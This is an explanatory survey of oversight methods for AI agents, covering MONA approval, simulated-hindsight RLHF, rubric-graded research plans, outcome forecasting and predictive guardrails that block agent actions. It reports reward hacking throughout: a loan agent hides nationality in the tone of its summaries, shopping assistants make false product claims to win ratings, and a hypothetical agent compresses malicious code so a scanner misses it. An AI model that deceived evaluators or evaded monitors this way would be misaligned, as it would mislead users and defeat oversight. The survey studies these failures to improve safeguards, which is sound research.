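In theory, one-step training doesn't have to limit performance. Suppose the approval for action a in state s is q_π(s, a), the expected future return if an expert with policy π takes over after the action. The agent then picks the action with the highest approval, and a standard result guarantees that it does at least as well as the expert. If the approval instead assumes that the best possible policy takes over, the agent's policy is optimal. These guarantees apply to the reward as specified, so they don't help if that reward is wrong.

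An overseer might try to improve the approval by letting another agent finish the task and using the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. A frozen model, which training never changed, read the summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. Hacking returned, as the trained agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The frozen model had learned no code, but it responded to the tone because a discouraging summary makes almost any reader more likely to reject the loan.

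### Showing the evaluator a simulated result

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Liang and colleagues start from a problem that one-step training doesn't address, which is that the model can influence the expectations behind its ratings. For example, a shopper who rates a sales assistant right after their conversation is partly rating how much they expect to enjoy the purchase, an expectation the assistant has just shaped.

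Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, b(s | z) the customer's belief about the state of the world s, and EU(s, z) the utility the customer can really expect in that state. An immediate rating reflects the foresight value:

V_foresight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

The assistant's words change z, so they can raise this value by making the customer believe in a better product. Simulated hindsight draws the state from a separate world model instead:

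V_hindsight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here w is the information the world model has. The method works only if w is independent of what the assistant said. When the world model is a language model, that means leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The world model may still make errors, but the assistant's statements can't cause them.

In the backup folder example, if the agent claims that "backups_old" is a duplicate and the world model receives that claim as input, it will probably simulate a disk with a second copy, and the evaluator will see no loss. A world model that receives only the disk's contents and the command isn't exposed to the claim. The agent can still come to prefer actions whose bad results the world model misses. Independence doesn't prevent this form of model exploitation.

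The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. For the folder, with weekly steps, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −20 and +1, this bound is 210 × 0.9^(N+1), which falls below 1 only after 50 simulated weeks. This is a worst-case bound, and the loss in the example appears after ten weeks.

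### Results with simulated customers

The researchers trained assistants for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. Each customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see the full table of features. The customer required a particular feature and in some cases also wanted the lowest price. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and simulated the outcome. It also gave the feedback by comparing pairs of conversations, either immediately or after learning whether the purchase had the required feature. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training.

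The true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two options had it, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third cost $1,010 with no resolution specified. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said the $1,010 set had 8K resolution. The one trained on simulated hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

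The table shows the shopping results for Llama 2 7B with PPO, which trains against a reward model, and with DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
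| PPO | After a result simulated by the assistant's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Assistants trained on immediate feedback delighted customers but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training on simulated hindsight made the advice useful on average, even with the weaker world model, although the average of 0.18 is still far below the 1 that a customer gets from the cheapest suitable product. In a separate test with Llama 3 8B, training with simulated hindsight on shopping alone raised the average score on hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43.

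However, the world model had little to predict, because the product table already listed whether a television had 8K resolution. The results are much weaker evidence about outcomes that the model would have to forecast.

### Results with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained on simulated hindsight. Both assistants were based on Llama 3 8B. People rated their assistant after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

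| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received almost the same first ratings, so people could not tell during the conversation which one was misleading them. An overseer who collected only those ratings would have missed the problem. Among users of the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility (p = 0.47).

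The reported p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in utility is probably too small. The assistants' replies were written in advance, so people in the same scenario seem to have read much the same text, and the study is closer to ten independent observations per assistant than to a hundred. Still, the assistant trained on hindsight did consistently better across the scenarios.

The team also compared the simulated evaluator with people. In ten scenarios with 30 people each, the language model always preferred the same store as the majority, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Matching the majority's preference in all ten scenarios is a good result, but with so few scenarios, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 74%.

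### Where each method fails

MONA would not have stopped the false claim about the television, because the whole deception fits into one reply, which the evaluator approves immediately. Training on immediate feedback in the shopping study was in effect foresight approval by someone who didn't know the facts, and it went badly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't address single-step hacks like this. To handle them, they would give the overseer better tools for judging individual actions.

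In the shop, the evaluator could have got the missing information from the product table. Liang and colleagues compared simulated hindsight with immediate feedback, but they didn't test feedback from someone who could read the table. So their experiments show that the evaluator needed more information, but not that it had to come from a simulated result.

The opposite failure occurs in the loan example, where the result is a bad guide because decisions based on nationality match the labels best. An evaluator who judges the summary by whether the final decision was "correct" will reward hidden references to nationality, and a more accurate simulator only strengthens that incentive.

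Farquhar and colleagues cite their experiment with the frozen model as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback. It wasn't a full test of RLHS, since a fixed formula set the reward and no evaluator looked at the result. But RLHS has the same weakness, because the assistant can still get approval by steering the simulated customer, as the loan agent steered the frozen model. The world model's predictions don't have to depend on what the assistant said, but the customer's choice must, because advice only helps if it influences the purchase.

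Judging a plan by its simulated outcome does harm when the simulation leaves something out. In one conversation, an assistant trained on hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too. A customer who learns only that the racks adjust has no reason to complain, so the label doesn't reflect the mistake, which lowers the true utility to 770 / 950, or about 0.81.

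Steering is also easier if simulated people have quirks that real people lack. *TellOnce* (2026), a study of coding agents that learn from corrections, compared simulated users with five AI researchers at 790 points in their work. When the researcher had corrected the agent, the simulated user identified the exact preference behind the correction 66.8% of the time. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that simulators trained only to predict ratings gave the most accurate feedback but behaved least like real users. Also training them on written thoughts and reactions made their behavior more realistic but their feedback somewhat less accurate. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), which rewards a recommender for simulated engagement, describes its simulator as a useful proxy but "not an oracle".

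Some developers can use real hindsight instead. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several of the user's later behaviours at different delays, rather than a single immediate reaction. If training starts to exploit one of these behaviours, the developers can identify and penalise it. This requires a product with enough users and a record of what they did next.

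### Steps between foresight and hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing approval from safest to least safe. They argue for this ranking but leave most of it untested.

| Approval is based on | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| A prediction of whether the action would help if the overseer did the rest | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| A prediction of how useful the action is if the agent continues | The agent can persuade the overseer |
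| A forecast from a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that a hack produces it |
| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| A simulation in which the agent finishes the task | The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The real result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

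RLHS is closest to the simulation in which the overseer finishes the task, except that a simulated customer takes the overseer's place. Even a simulation in which the agent finishes the task has one safety advantage, since the agent can't learn hacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out. For example, if the simulated computer has no backup alerts, training in it can't teach an agent to disable them.

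### Costs and suitable tasks

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, such as AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol. Letting the agent explain an unusual action before the overseer rates it would recover some of these strategies. But explanations also expose the overseer to more persuasion, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that they make single-step hacking more likely.

MONA's creators did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually detect and fix. They expect it to become useful when developers can no longer do so. For example, an agent trained to make money might discover that it can send malicious code by email. If ordinary reinforcement learning also penalises the agent whenever a scanner catches the code, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent gains nothing from compressing the code,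 because that step doesn't look more useful to the overseer, even if the overseer has never thought of this trick.

Foresight approval suits long tasks in which early steps can affect how success is later checked, such as when an AI writes its own tests or works near the sensors that measure success. Each step has to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable damage on its own. Simulated hindsight suits advice to a person who then makes a decision, such as what to buy, if the outcome is easy to simulate and fairly measures what the person wanted. It is a poor fit for lending decisions based on biased data.

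The two approaches conflict less than they appear to, because some of what hindsight reveals is already true before the action. For example, "backups_old" either has a second copy or doesn't before anyone deletes it. Under MONA's rule, an overseer may not observe the consequences of deleting the folder but may search the other drives before approving the deletion. That search would expose a false claim that a second copy exists, without any simulation.

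Simulated hindsight has its own weakness when the outcome depends on something that can't be looked up, such as what the user will need in ten weeks. Suppose a second copy exists in nine of ten simulated futures, and interrupting the user to ask first lowers an outcome's value by 0.2. If the copy exists, deletion is worth 1 and asking is worth 0.8. If not, deletion is worth about −6 and asking is worth −0.2. An evaluator who compares one simulated future for each action will prefer deletion nine times in ten, although deletion is worth 0.3 on average and asking is worth 0.7. A reward model fitted to these comparisons, as in RLHF, would rate deletion higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. To avoid this, the evaluator could score each future on a numerical scale, so that the size of the rare loss counts, or see a whole set of futures before choosing.

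## Grading written plans against checklists

An overseer can also grade a plan without simulating anything, by checking its text against a list of requirements (a rubric). For the backup folder, the rubric might require that the plan include looking for a second copy and consulting the user before deleting anything. The grade is a form of foresight approval, because the overseer assigns it without seeing what the plan leads to.

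This method suits research plans because carrying out one plan can take an expert a hundred hours, and in fields like medicine, letting a half-trained model learn by trial and error would be unethical.

### From a published paper to a reward

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained language models to write research plans without running any of them. They extracted the rubrics from published papers instead of paying experts to write them:

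1. A language model reads a paper and writes up to three research goals. Each comes with 15 rubric items and a reference solution that summarises what the paper did.
2. A second model cuts each rubric to ten items and keeps the best goal from each paper.
3. The model in training sees only the goal and writes several plans of up to 750 words.
4. A frozen copy of the same model grades the plans. It sees the rubric and the reference solution, which should make grading easier than planning.
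5. Training makes the plans that scored above their group's average more likely.

For each item, the grader looks at the relevant part of the plan and lists which of seven general guidelines it violates. The guidelines ask whether that part meets the item, explains how in detail, avoids serious flaws, justifies its choices, keeps costs down, raises no ethical problems and fits the rest of the plan. An item counts as met only if the list of violations is empty. The reward is

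reward = (items met / total items) − penalty

where the penalty is 1 if the plan is too long or lacks the required format, and 0 otherwise.

### One plan, item by item

One goal was to design a system that automatically improves the documentation of software tools, based on language models' attempts to use those tools. Three stronger models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) graded one plan written before training and one written after. The table shows how many of the three graders passed each item.

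| Rubric item | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Runs without manual work | 1 | 3 |
| 2. Revises repeatedly, using feedback from tool use | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Corrects inconsistent, missing and wrong information | 1 | 3 |
| 4. Scales to many tools without much more computation | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Keeps up as the tools change | 3 | 3 |
| 6. Learns by trial and error | 0 | 3 |
| 7. Explores a wide range of uses | 0 | 0 |
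| 8. Stops revising once new versions barely differ | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Handles complex combinations of inputs | 0 | 1 |
| 10. Works for different language models | 0 | 0 |

On item 1, the earlier plan included a claim that it needed no human annotation, but it relied on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. Claude passed the item anyway, while GPT-5 and Gemini failed it because of the contradiction. On item 6, the earlier plan only involved analysing logs of past tool use. The later plan added an agent that tries the tools and records what happens, and all three judges passed it.

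Claude's score therefore rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and the other two judges' scores rose from 0.2 to 0.5. (At 751 words, the earlier plan's 0.4 would have become −0.6.)

The later plan also has many precise thresholds. For example, it accepts a revision only if confidence exceeds 0.85. Such a number is easy to write and makes a plan look specific, but no judge could tell from the text whether 0.85 would work.

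### What experts thought of the plans

The main test compared a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after training on goals from 6,872 machine-learning papers. Twenty-five experts compared the two versions' plans for 100 new goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes per comparison and 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for 2. The average score rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan.

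The trained model's plans did best on meeting the stated requirements, where they won 77% of comparisons. They won only 44% on how clear they were to execute and 36% on feasibility.

The three stronger models also graded plans for goals from medical papers and from recent preprints in eight subjects. Across these goals and the machine learning ones, training raised the share of checklist items that plans met by three to six percentage points, a relative gain of 12 to 22%. The trained models' plans still met fewer than half the items.

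These shares depend on the grader. For machine-learning plans, the experts considered 74% of the items met before training and 80% after it, while the three models' average rose from 26% to 31%. When experts marked an item as met, the models agreed between 22% and 49% of the time. An overseer can therefore use rubric scores to compare plans marked by the same grader, but not to approve every plan above a fixed score such as 60%.

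### What the training grader got wrong

In early experiments, training made the plans much longer. A longer plan has more chances to address each item, and language-model judges also tend to score longer answers higher. Goel and colleagues therefore introduced the 750-word limit. They also found smaller models too lenient as graders, so they told the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it.

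These changes delayed the problem but did not remove it. The frozen grader's scores kept rising throughout training, while Claude's scores for the same plans stopped keeping pace after about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the weaker grader may have wrongly rewarded. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100. They could identify this problem only because they had a stronger judge, and they note that a developer training a frontier model would need human experts instead.

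The frozen grader also rated the plans as more economical as training went on, while Claude rated them as less economical. The experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude was right.

Even the stronger judge was inconsistent. Claude scored the trained models higher than the untrained one when it graded preprint and medical plans item by item, but when it compared whole plans directly, it chose the trained models' plans only about 29% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini preferred the trained models' plans in both fields. No experts compared plans in these fields, so it's unclear which judge was right.

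A method with published results can also score below an untested plan if it is described badly. In tests with a smaller model, Claude graded the reference solutions, which summarised what the published papers had done. These met 24% of the checklist items, while plans from the trained 4-billion-parameter model met 30%. The researchers attribute the low score to important details missing from the summaries, which is probably right.

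### Earning points by repeating the question

The first five items in the table largely restate the research goal, which asked for qualities such as being automatic, scalable and up to date, so a planner can find them by reading the goal. The other five, such as exploring a wide range of uses, require some idea of how to solve the problem. Across the three judges, the trained model's plan gained four passes on the first five items and four on the rest, so half of its improvement came from requirements already stated in the goal.

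*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem criterion leakage and measures it by asking a language model whether it can infer each criterion from the question alone. The model could do so for 31% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning dataset and 34% of those in their preprint dataset. A model can score on such criteria by paraphrasing the question.

Leaked criteria still have some value, since a plan that ignores a stated constraint is a bad plan. The seven guidelines also require an explanation of *how* the plan meets each item, so a careful grader should not give full marks for merely paraphrasing the criteria. But as more criteria leak, the reward increasingly measures whether a model follows instructions rather than whether it can design research.

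PaperGym reduces leakage by splitting each paper into its goal, background, method and experimental design. A language model writes the question from the goal and background, and the reference answer from the method and experimental design. Another model then proposes ten criteria from the question alone and ten from the question and answer together. After merging duplicates, it keeps the ten most important. In the resulting set of 20,000 questions, the leakage rate was 3.7%. (The same model wrote the criteria and measured the leakage, so an independent check would be useful.)

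Training then uses each rubric in two stages. First, the model writes a plan without the rubric, while a copy given the rubric computes probabilities for each next token, and the model learns to match them. The rubric score then serves as a reward, as in the earlier method. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.7 to 38.6, compared with about 36 for either stage alone.

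To test the data separately, Wang and colleagues trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on PaperGym and on RubricHub Science, an existing dataset with 17% leakage. A language model then picked the best of three plans for each goal in the machine-learning test set of Goel and colleagues:

| Model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Trained on PaperGym | 58.1% |
| Trained on RubricHub Science | 28.2% |
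| Untrained | 13.7% |

PaperGym was clearly the better training set according to this judge. But the datasets differ in more than leakage, so the result doesn't show how much the lower leakage contributed. Another experiment makes that contribution harder to estimate. Criteria written from the question alone produced a slightly better model than criteria written with the published answer in view, although combining both worked best. It would be odd for the question-only criteria to do better if knowledge of the answer were the main thing that made a rubric useful.

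### When researchers carried out the ideas

Neither study ran the plans, so neither shows whether a better grade leads to better research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this for ideas that experts had already scored. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

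The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

As written plans, the AI's ideas scored higher on every measure. After execution they scored lower on every measure, although with only 43 ideas the final differences between the two groups were not significant. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly more than the other group's on all four measures. An overseer who chose between the two sources using the first scores would have favoured the AI's ideas because of an advantage that disappeared after execution.

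The first scores did not predict effectiveness well within each group either. The correlation between expected and observed effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. These figures are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54, and disagreement between reviewers would lower the measured correlation. Still, there is no sign of a correlation strong enough for a score to replace the experiment.

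Some of the problems were visible in the written ideas. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and several called for large studies with human raters that the researchers could not afford. A good checklist could catch both problems. Other weaknesses appeared only in the results, as when a method was little better than a simple prompt. Before execution, reviewers had often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work, though one of them called the outcome "pretty hard to predict".

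This study used people's overall scores, not item-by-item grades, and a model from 2024, so it doesn't directly test the rubrics of Goel and colleagues. But it does bear on their finding that experts expected the trained model's plans to lead to better outcomes in 73% of comparisons, because predictions of this kind failed here.

### Forecasting the result instead

A forecaster can learn from real results, which a checklist leaves out. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from published papers, along with the benchmarks used to compare them. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which method won on more of the benchmarks. They let it search papers published before June 2024 and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included a newer idea.

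The trained system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without this training. The test presented each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so the system could not benefit from favouring whichever idea came first. Training on the results alone worked far better than training on the model's own written reasoning, which left accuracy at 48%. The forecasts therefore come without the explanations that a checklist provides.

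In a published comparison, the paper's own method usually wins, so a model might pick the winner just by recognising the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested 289 other features that might serve as shortcuts, such as mathematical complexity. On average, accuracy was 81% when the feature pointed to the winner and 69% when it didn't, which suggests that the model relies partly on superficial cues.

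The comparison with people was much smaller, with 45 harder pairs about language models. The system got 29 right (64.4%), while a majority vote of five experts per pair got 22 right (48.9%). The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction and might have done better with more time.

The most relevant test used 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, including some written by AI. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline and was right about 21 of them (63.6%). With so few cases, the true accuracy could be from about 47% to 78%, so this result alone doesn't rule out guessing. Always predicting that the baseline would win might also score well if most new ideas fail.

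*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach with results from public leaderboards. Small trained models matched or beat frontier models at comparing research ideas. The paper proposes using such forecasters as reward models for AI agents that do research, but it has too few experiments so far to show how well they would choose ideas.

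Suppose 20 of 100 new ideas would beat their baselines, and a forecaster is right 64% of the time about both successes and failures. The forecaster would mark about 42 ideas as promising, and about 13 of those would succeed. Testing the marked ideas first would raise the success rate from 20% to 31%, which would save considerable time when each test takes a hundred hours. But if a developer used the same forecasts as training labels, more than two thirds of the "success" labels would be wrong.

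A checklist is more dependable for questions that a grader can answer from the text, such as whether a plan includes a control group or a step to look for another copy of "backups_old" before deleting it. The checklist can't show whether the treatment will work or whether the search will find a copy.

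## Predicting the consequences of an agent's action before it runs

An overseer may have only seconds to judge each command from a running agent, and people can't read them all. A predictive guardrail automates this judgement by forecasting an action's consequences before the action runs, and it may block the action. The forecast serves as a label for an outcome that hasn't happened yet and won't happen if the guardrail blocks the action.

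### From a proposed action to a decision

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, describe such a guardrail for agents that operate a computer. With the backup folder, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes to delete "backups_old".
2. A world model forecasts the consequences. Here it is a language model that receives the current screen, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a set of safety policies. It writes a short-term forecast (the folder disappears and the disk has more free space) and a long-term one (the user may be unable to restore old files).
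3. The world model lists the policies that this outcome would violate, such as a ban on destroying data that may be irreplaceable. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score.
4. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives the forecast and some advice, such as to look for a second copy first. It revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check. The loop ends after a set number of attempts.

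The world model describes long-term effects in a single step, because simulating the steps in between would let errors build up.

A guardrail can also intervene before the agent proposes its next action. In *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the world model predicts the state after the current action, and the guardrail removes any tools that could do irreversible harm in that state. For example, it might withhold the delete command until the agent has found a second copy. It also blocks unsafe actions that the agent still proposes.

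The probability of harm at which a guardrail intervenes matters a great deal. Suppose the forecast gives a probability p that no second copy exists. In the earlier example, deletion was worth 1 with a second copy and −6 without one, while asking the user first was worth 0.8 and −0.2. On average, deletion is worth 1 − 7p and asking is worth 0.8 − p, so asking is better once p exceeds 1/30, or about 3%. A guardrail that intervenes only when harm is more likely than not would allow the deletion at p = 10%, even though asking is better.

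*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the threshold from α, the acceptable share of safe runs that trigger an alarm. It takes the highest risk score from each of n safe runs, sorts these scores from low to high, and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 safe runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th score, and about one new safe run in twenty will trigger an alarm. This works only if the new runs resemble the old ones. DreamGuard's thresholds came from one benchmark, where it raised alarms in 3.7% of safe test runs. On three other benchmarks, the same thresholds gave false alarm rates of 10% to 29%.

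### Reported gains from SafePred and SeerGuard

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They used 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, which covered planted instructions and the agent's own misbehaviour. They also used 84 web tasks from WASP, in which attackers plant instructions on the pages the agent reads. Their comparison included HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail that judges actions without forecasting their consequences.

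| | No guardrail | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: followed the safety policies | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm: completed the task | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP: followed the safety policies | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, probably because it advises the agent as well as blocking actions. But it nearly doubled the number of tokens per task on OS-Harm and increased the time from 79 to 233 seconds.

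These results provide little evidence about delayed harm, which is the main reason to forecast. Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks they used involve long-term risks, and the agent already followed the policies in 41 of those without a guardrail, compared with all 44 with SafePred. The 35% completion rate that the paper gives for these tasks is actually the rate for all 100. The paper's other totals imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without a guardrail.

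Lin and colleagues later ran SafePred on recorded agent runs from four other benchmarks, and it flagged only 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs. Lin's team was promoting a competing system, and judging recorded runs differs from guiding a live agent. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that SafePred's results depend heavily on the tasks.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, built a guardrail for agents that operate a phone. It first screens the user's request. Then, before each action, a model with 8 billion parameters describes the screen that would follow and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task, with no chance to revise. The test used 150 risky tasks and 100 harmless ones, and two main scores:

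risk cost = 0.8 × share of risky tasks completed + 0.2 × share of harmless tasks refused

safety utility = 0.8 × share of risky tasks refused + 0.2 × share of harmless tasks completed

For an agent based on Qwen3-VL, the risk cost fell from 0.347 to 0.135 and the safety utility rose from 0.191 to 0.596. Yu and colleagues also report both scores with other weights, which makes it possible to work out the four shares:

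| | No guardrail | SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks completed | 43% | 13% |
| Risky tasks refused | 13% | 66% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 42% | 34% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0% | 17% |

SeerGuard prevented most of the risky completions, but it also made the agent refuse about one harmless task in six. The safety utility score gives those refusals little weight. With equal weights, the score of an agent based on GPT-5.1 fell from 0.703 to 0.668.

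Most of the improvement came from checking actions. With only that check, the Qwen3-VL agent's risk cost was 0.141, compared with 0.310 when SeerGuard only screened requests. This makes sense because 136 of the 150 risky tasks began with a harmless-sounding request. It's less clear how much the forecasting training helped. An ordinary Qwen3-VL model without that training reduced the risk cost to 0.170 in the same role. SeerGuard's model answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 70.2% for the ordinary model and 83.2% for people.

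### Three degrees of reliance on forecasts

These gains could come from accurate forecasts or simply from having a second check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to separate the two. They first varied how much influence the forecasts had:

- With **no prediction**, the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- With **advisory prediction**, the agent may request a forecast and is free to ignore it.
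- With **enforced prediction**, a guardrail checks the agent's actions and sends back any that it blocks. The agent must revise them and pass the check again.

Four models served as agents, each also acting as its own world model. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style workflows with rules about which tools, files and information the agent may use. The physical tasks came from IS-Bench, a simulation of household chores. On HarnessAudit, the safety adherence score starts at 100 and falls with each violation, up to a cap, and the task completion score includes partial credit.

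| Agent | Adherence: none | Advisory | Enforced | Completion: none | Advisory | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforced prediction raised adherence for all four agents on these tasks. For GPT-5.6-Terra, it raised adherence by 5.78 points but lowered completion by 4.66 points. The smaller differences in the table may be noise, since the three baselines Zhao and colleagues report for the Qwen agent without predictions range from 76.8 to 78.8.

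Advisory prediction had little effect, partly because the agents often didn't request forecasts. They did so in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks and at most 16% of the household ones. On the digital tasks, they changed their next action after about nine in ten forecasts, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action was only 0% to 20%. In one case, an agent about to file a compliance report requested a forecast, which put the risk at zero. The agent filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded an access violation.

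Better forecasts alone might not solve this. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could try out actions in an exact copy of their environment, so the predictions were correct. Most of the models still did slightly worse on average than without the copy. They often had trouble deciding when to simulate and what to conclude from the result.

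Enforced prediction had mixed results on household tasks. The share of tasks that the Gemini agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33%, while the GLM agent's share fell from 28% to 21%. The other two agents' shares fell slightly.

In one household simulation, a guardrail allowed an unsafe action that it had first blocked. The agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked this and recommended switching the strip off, which was impossible in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although its output still described the strip as live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

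Enforced prediction also raised average token use from about 135,000 to 850,000 per digital task, a factor of 6.3, and roughly tripled it for household tasks.

### Forecasts that were deliberately wrong

If a guardrail works because its forecasts are right, wrong forecasts should make the agent less safe. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering the forecasts in the enforced setting. These are the HarnessAudit results for the Qwen agent:

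| What the guardrail used | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Forecasts with unrelated text as the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverted forecasts make the guardrail block actions that the world model predicts are harmless and allow those it predicts are risky. Yet they gave the highest adherence in the table. With inverted forecasts, the Gemini agent scored a perfect 100 for adherence but 4.7 for completion. The low completion score suggests that the guardrail stops the agent before it gets far enough to break many rules, since most steps in a task, such as opening a file, are harmless.

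A high safety score can't show that the forecasts are right, because an agent that does nothing also gets one. Reporting the task completion rate alongside it helps, but counting the tasks an agent finishes without a violation is better, because two separate averages can hide that the finished tasks were the unsafe ones.

Zhao and colleagues also see the result with unrelated text as a sign that agents don't use the content of the forecasts. This conclusion seems too strong. The unrelated text replaced the explanation but not the world model's judgement of whether the action was risky, so the guardrail could still block risky actions. The agent lost the reason for the block and the advice on what to do instead, which would explain why completion fell by about ten points.

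*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the content of a forecast can help. It trained a guardrail to summarise what would happen next and then use the summary to judge safety. Training rewarded summaries for matching the rest of the run and for leading to correct judgements. On three benchmarks, the average rate of successful attacks or unsafe outcomes was 12.3% when the guardrail skipped the summary, 7.2% when it wrote one, and 5.2% when it received a summary of the true continuation. The 12.3% figure may exaggerate the benefit of summaries, because the guardrail had learned to work with them. But a version never trained on forecasting had an even higher rate, 14.9%.

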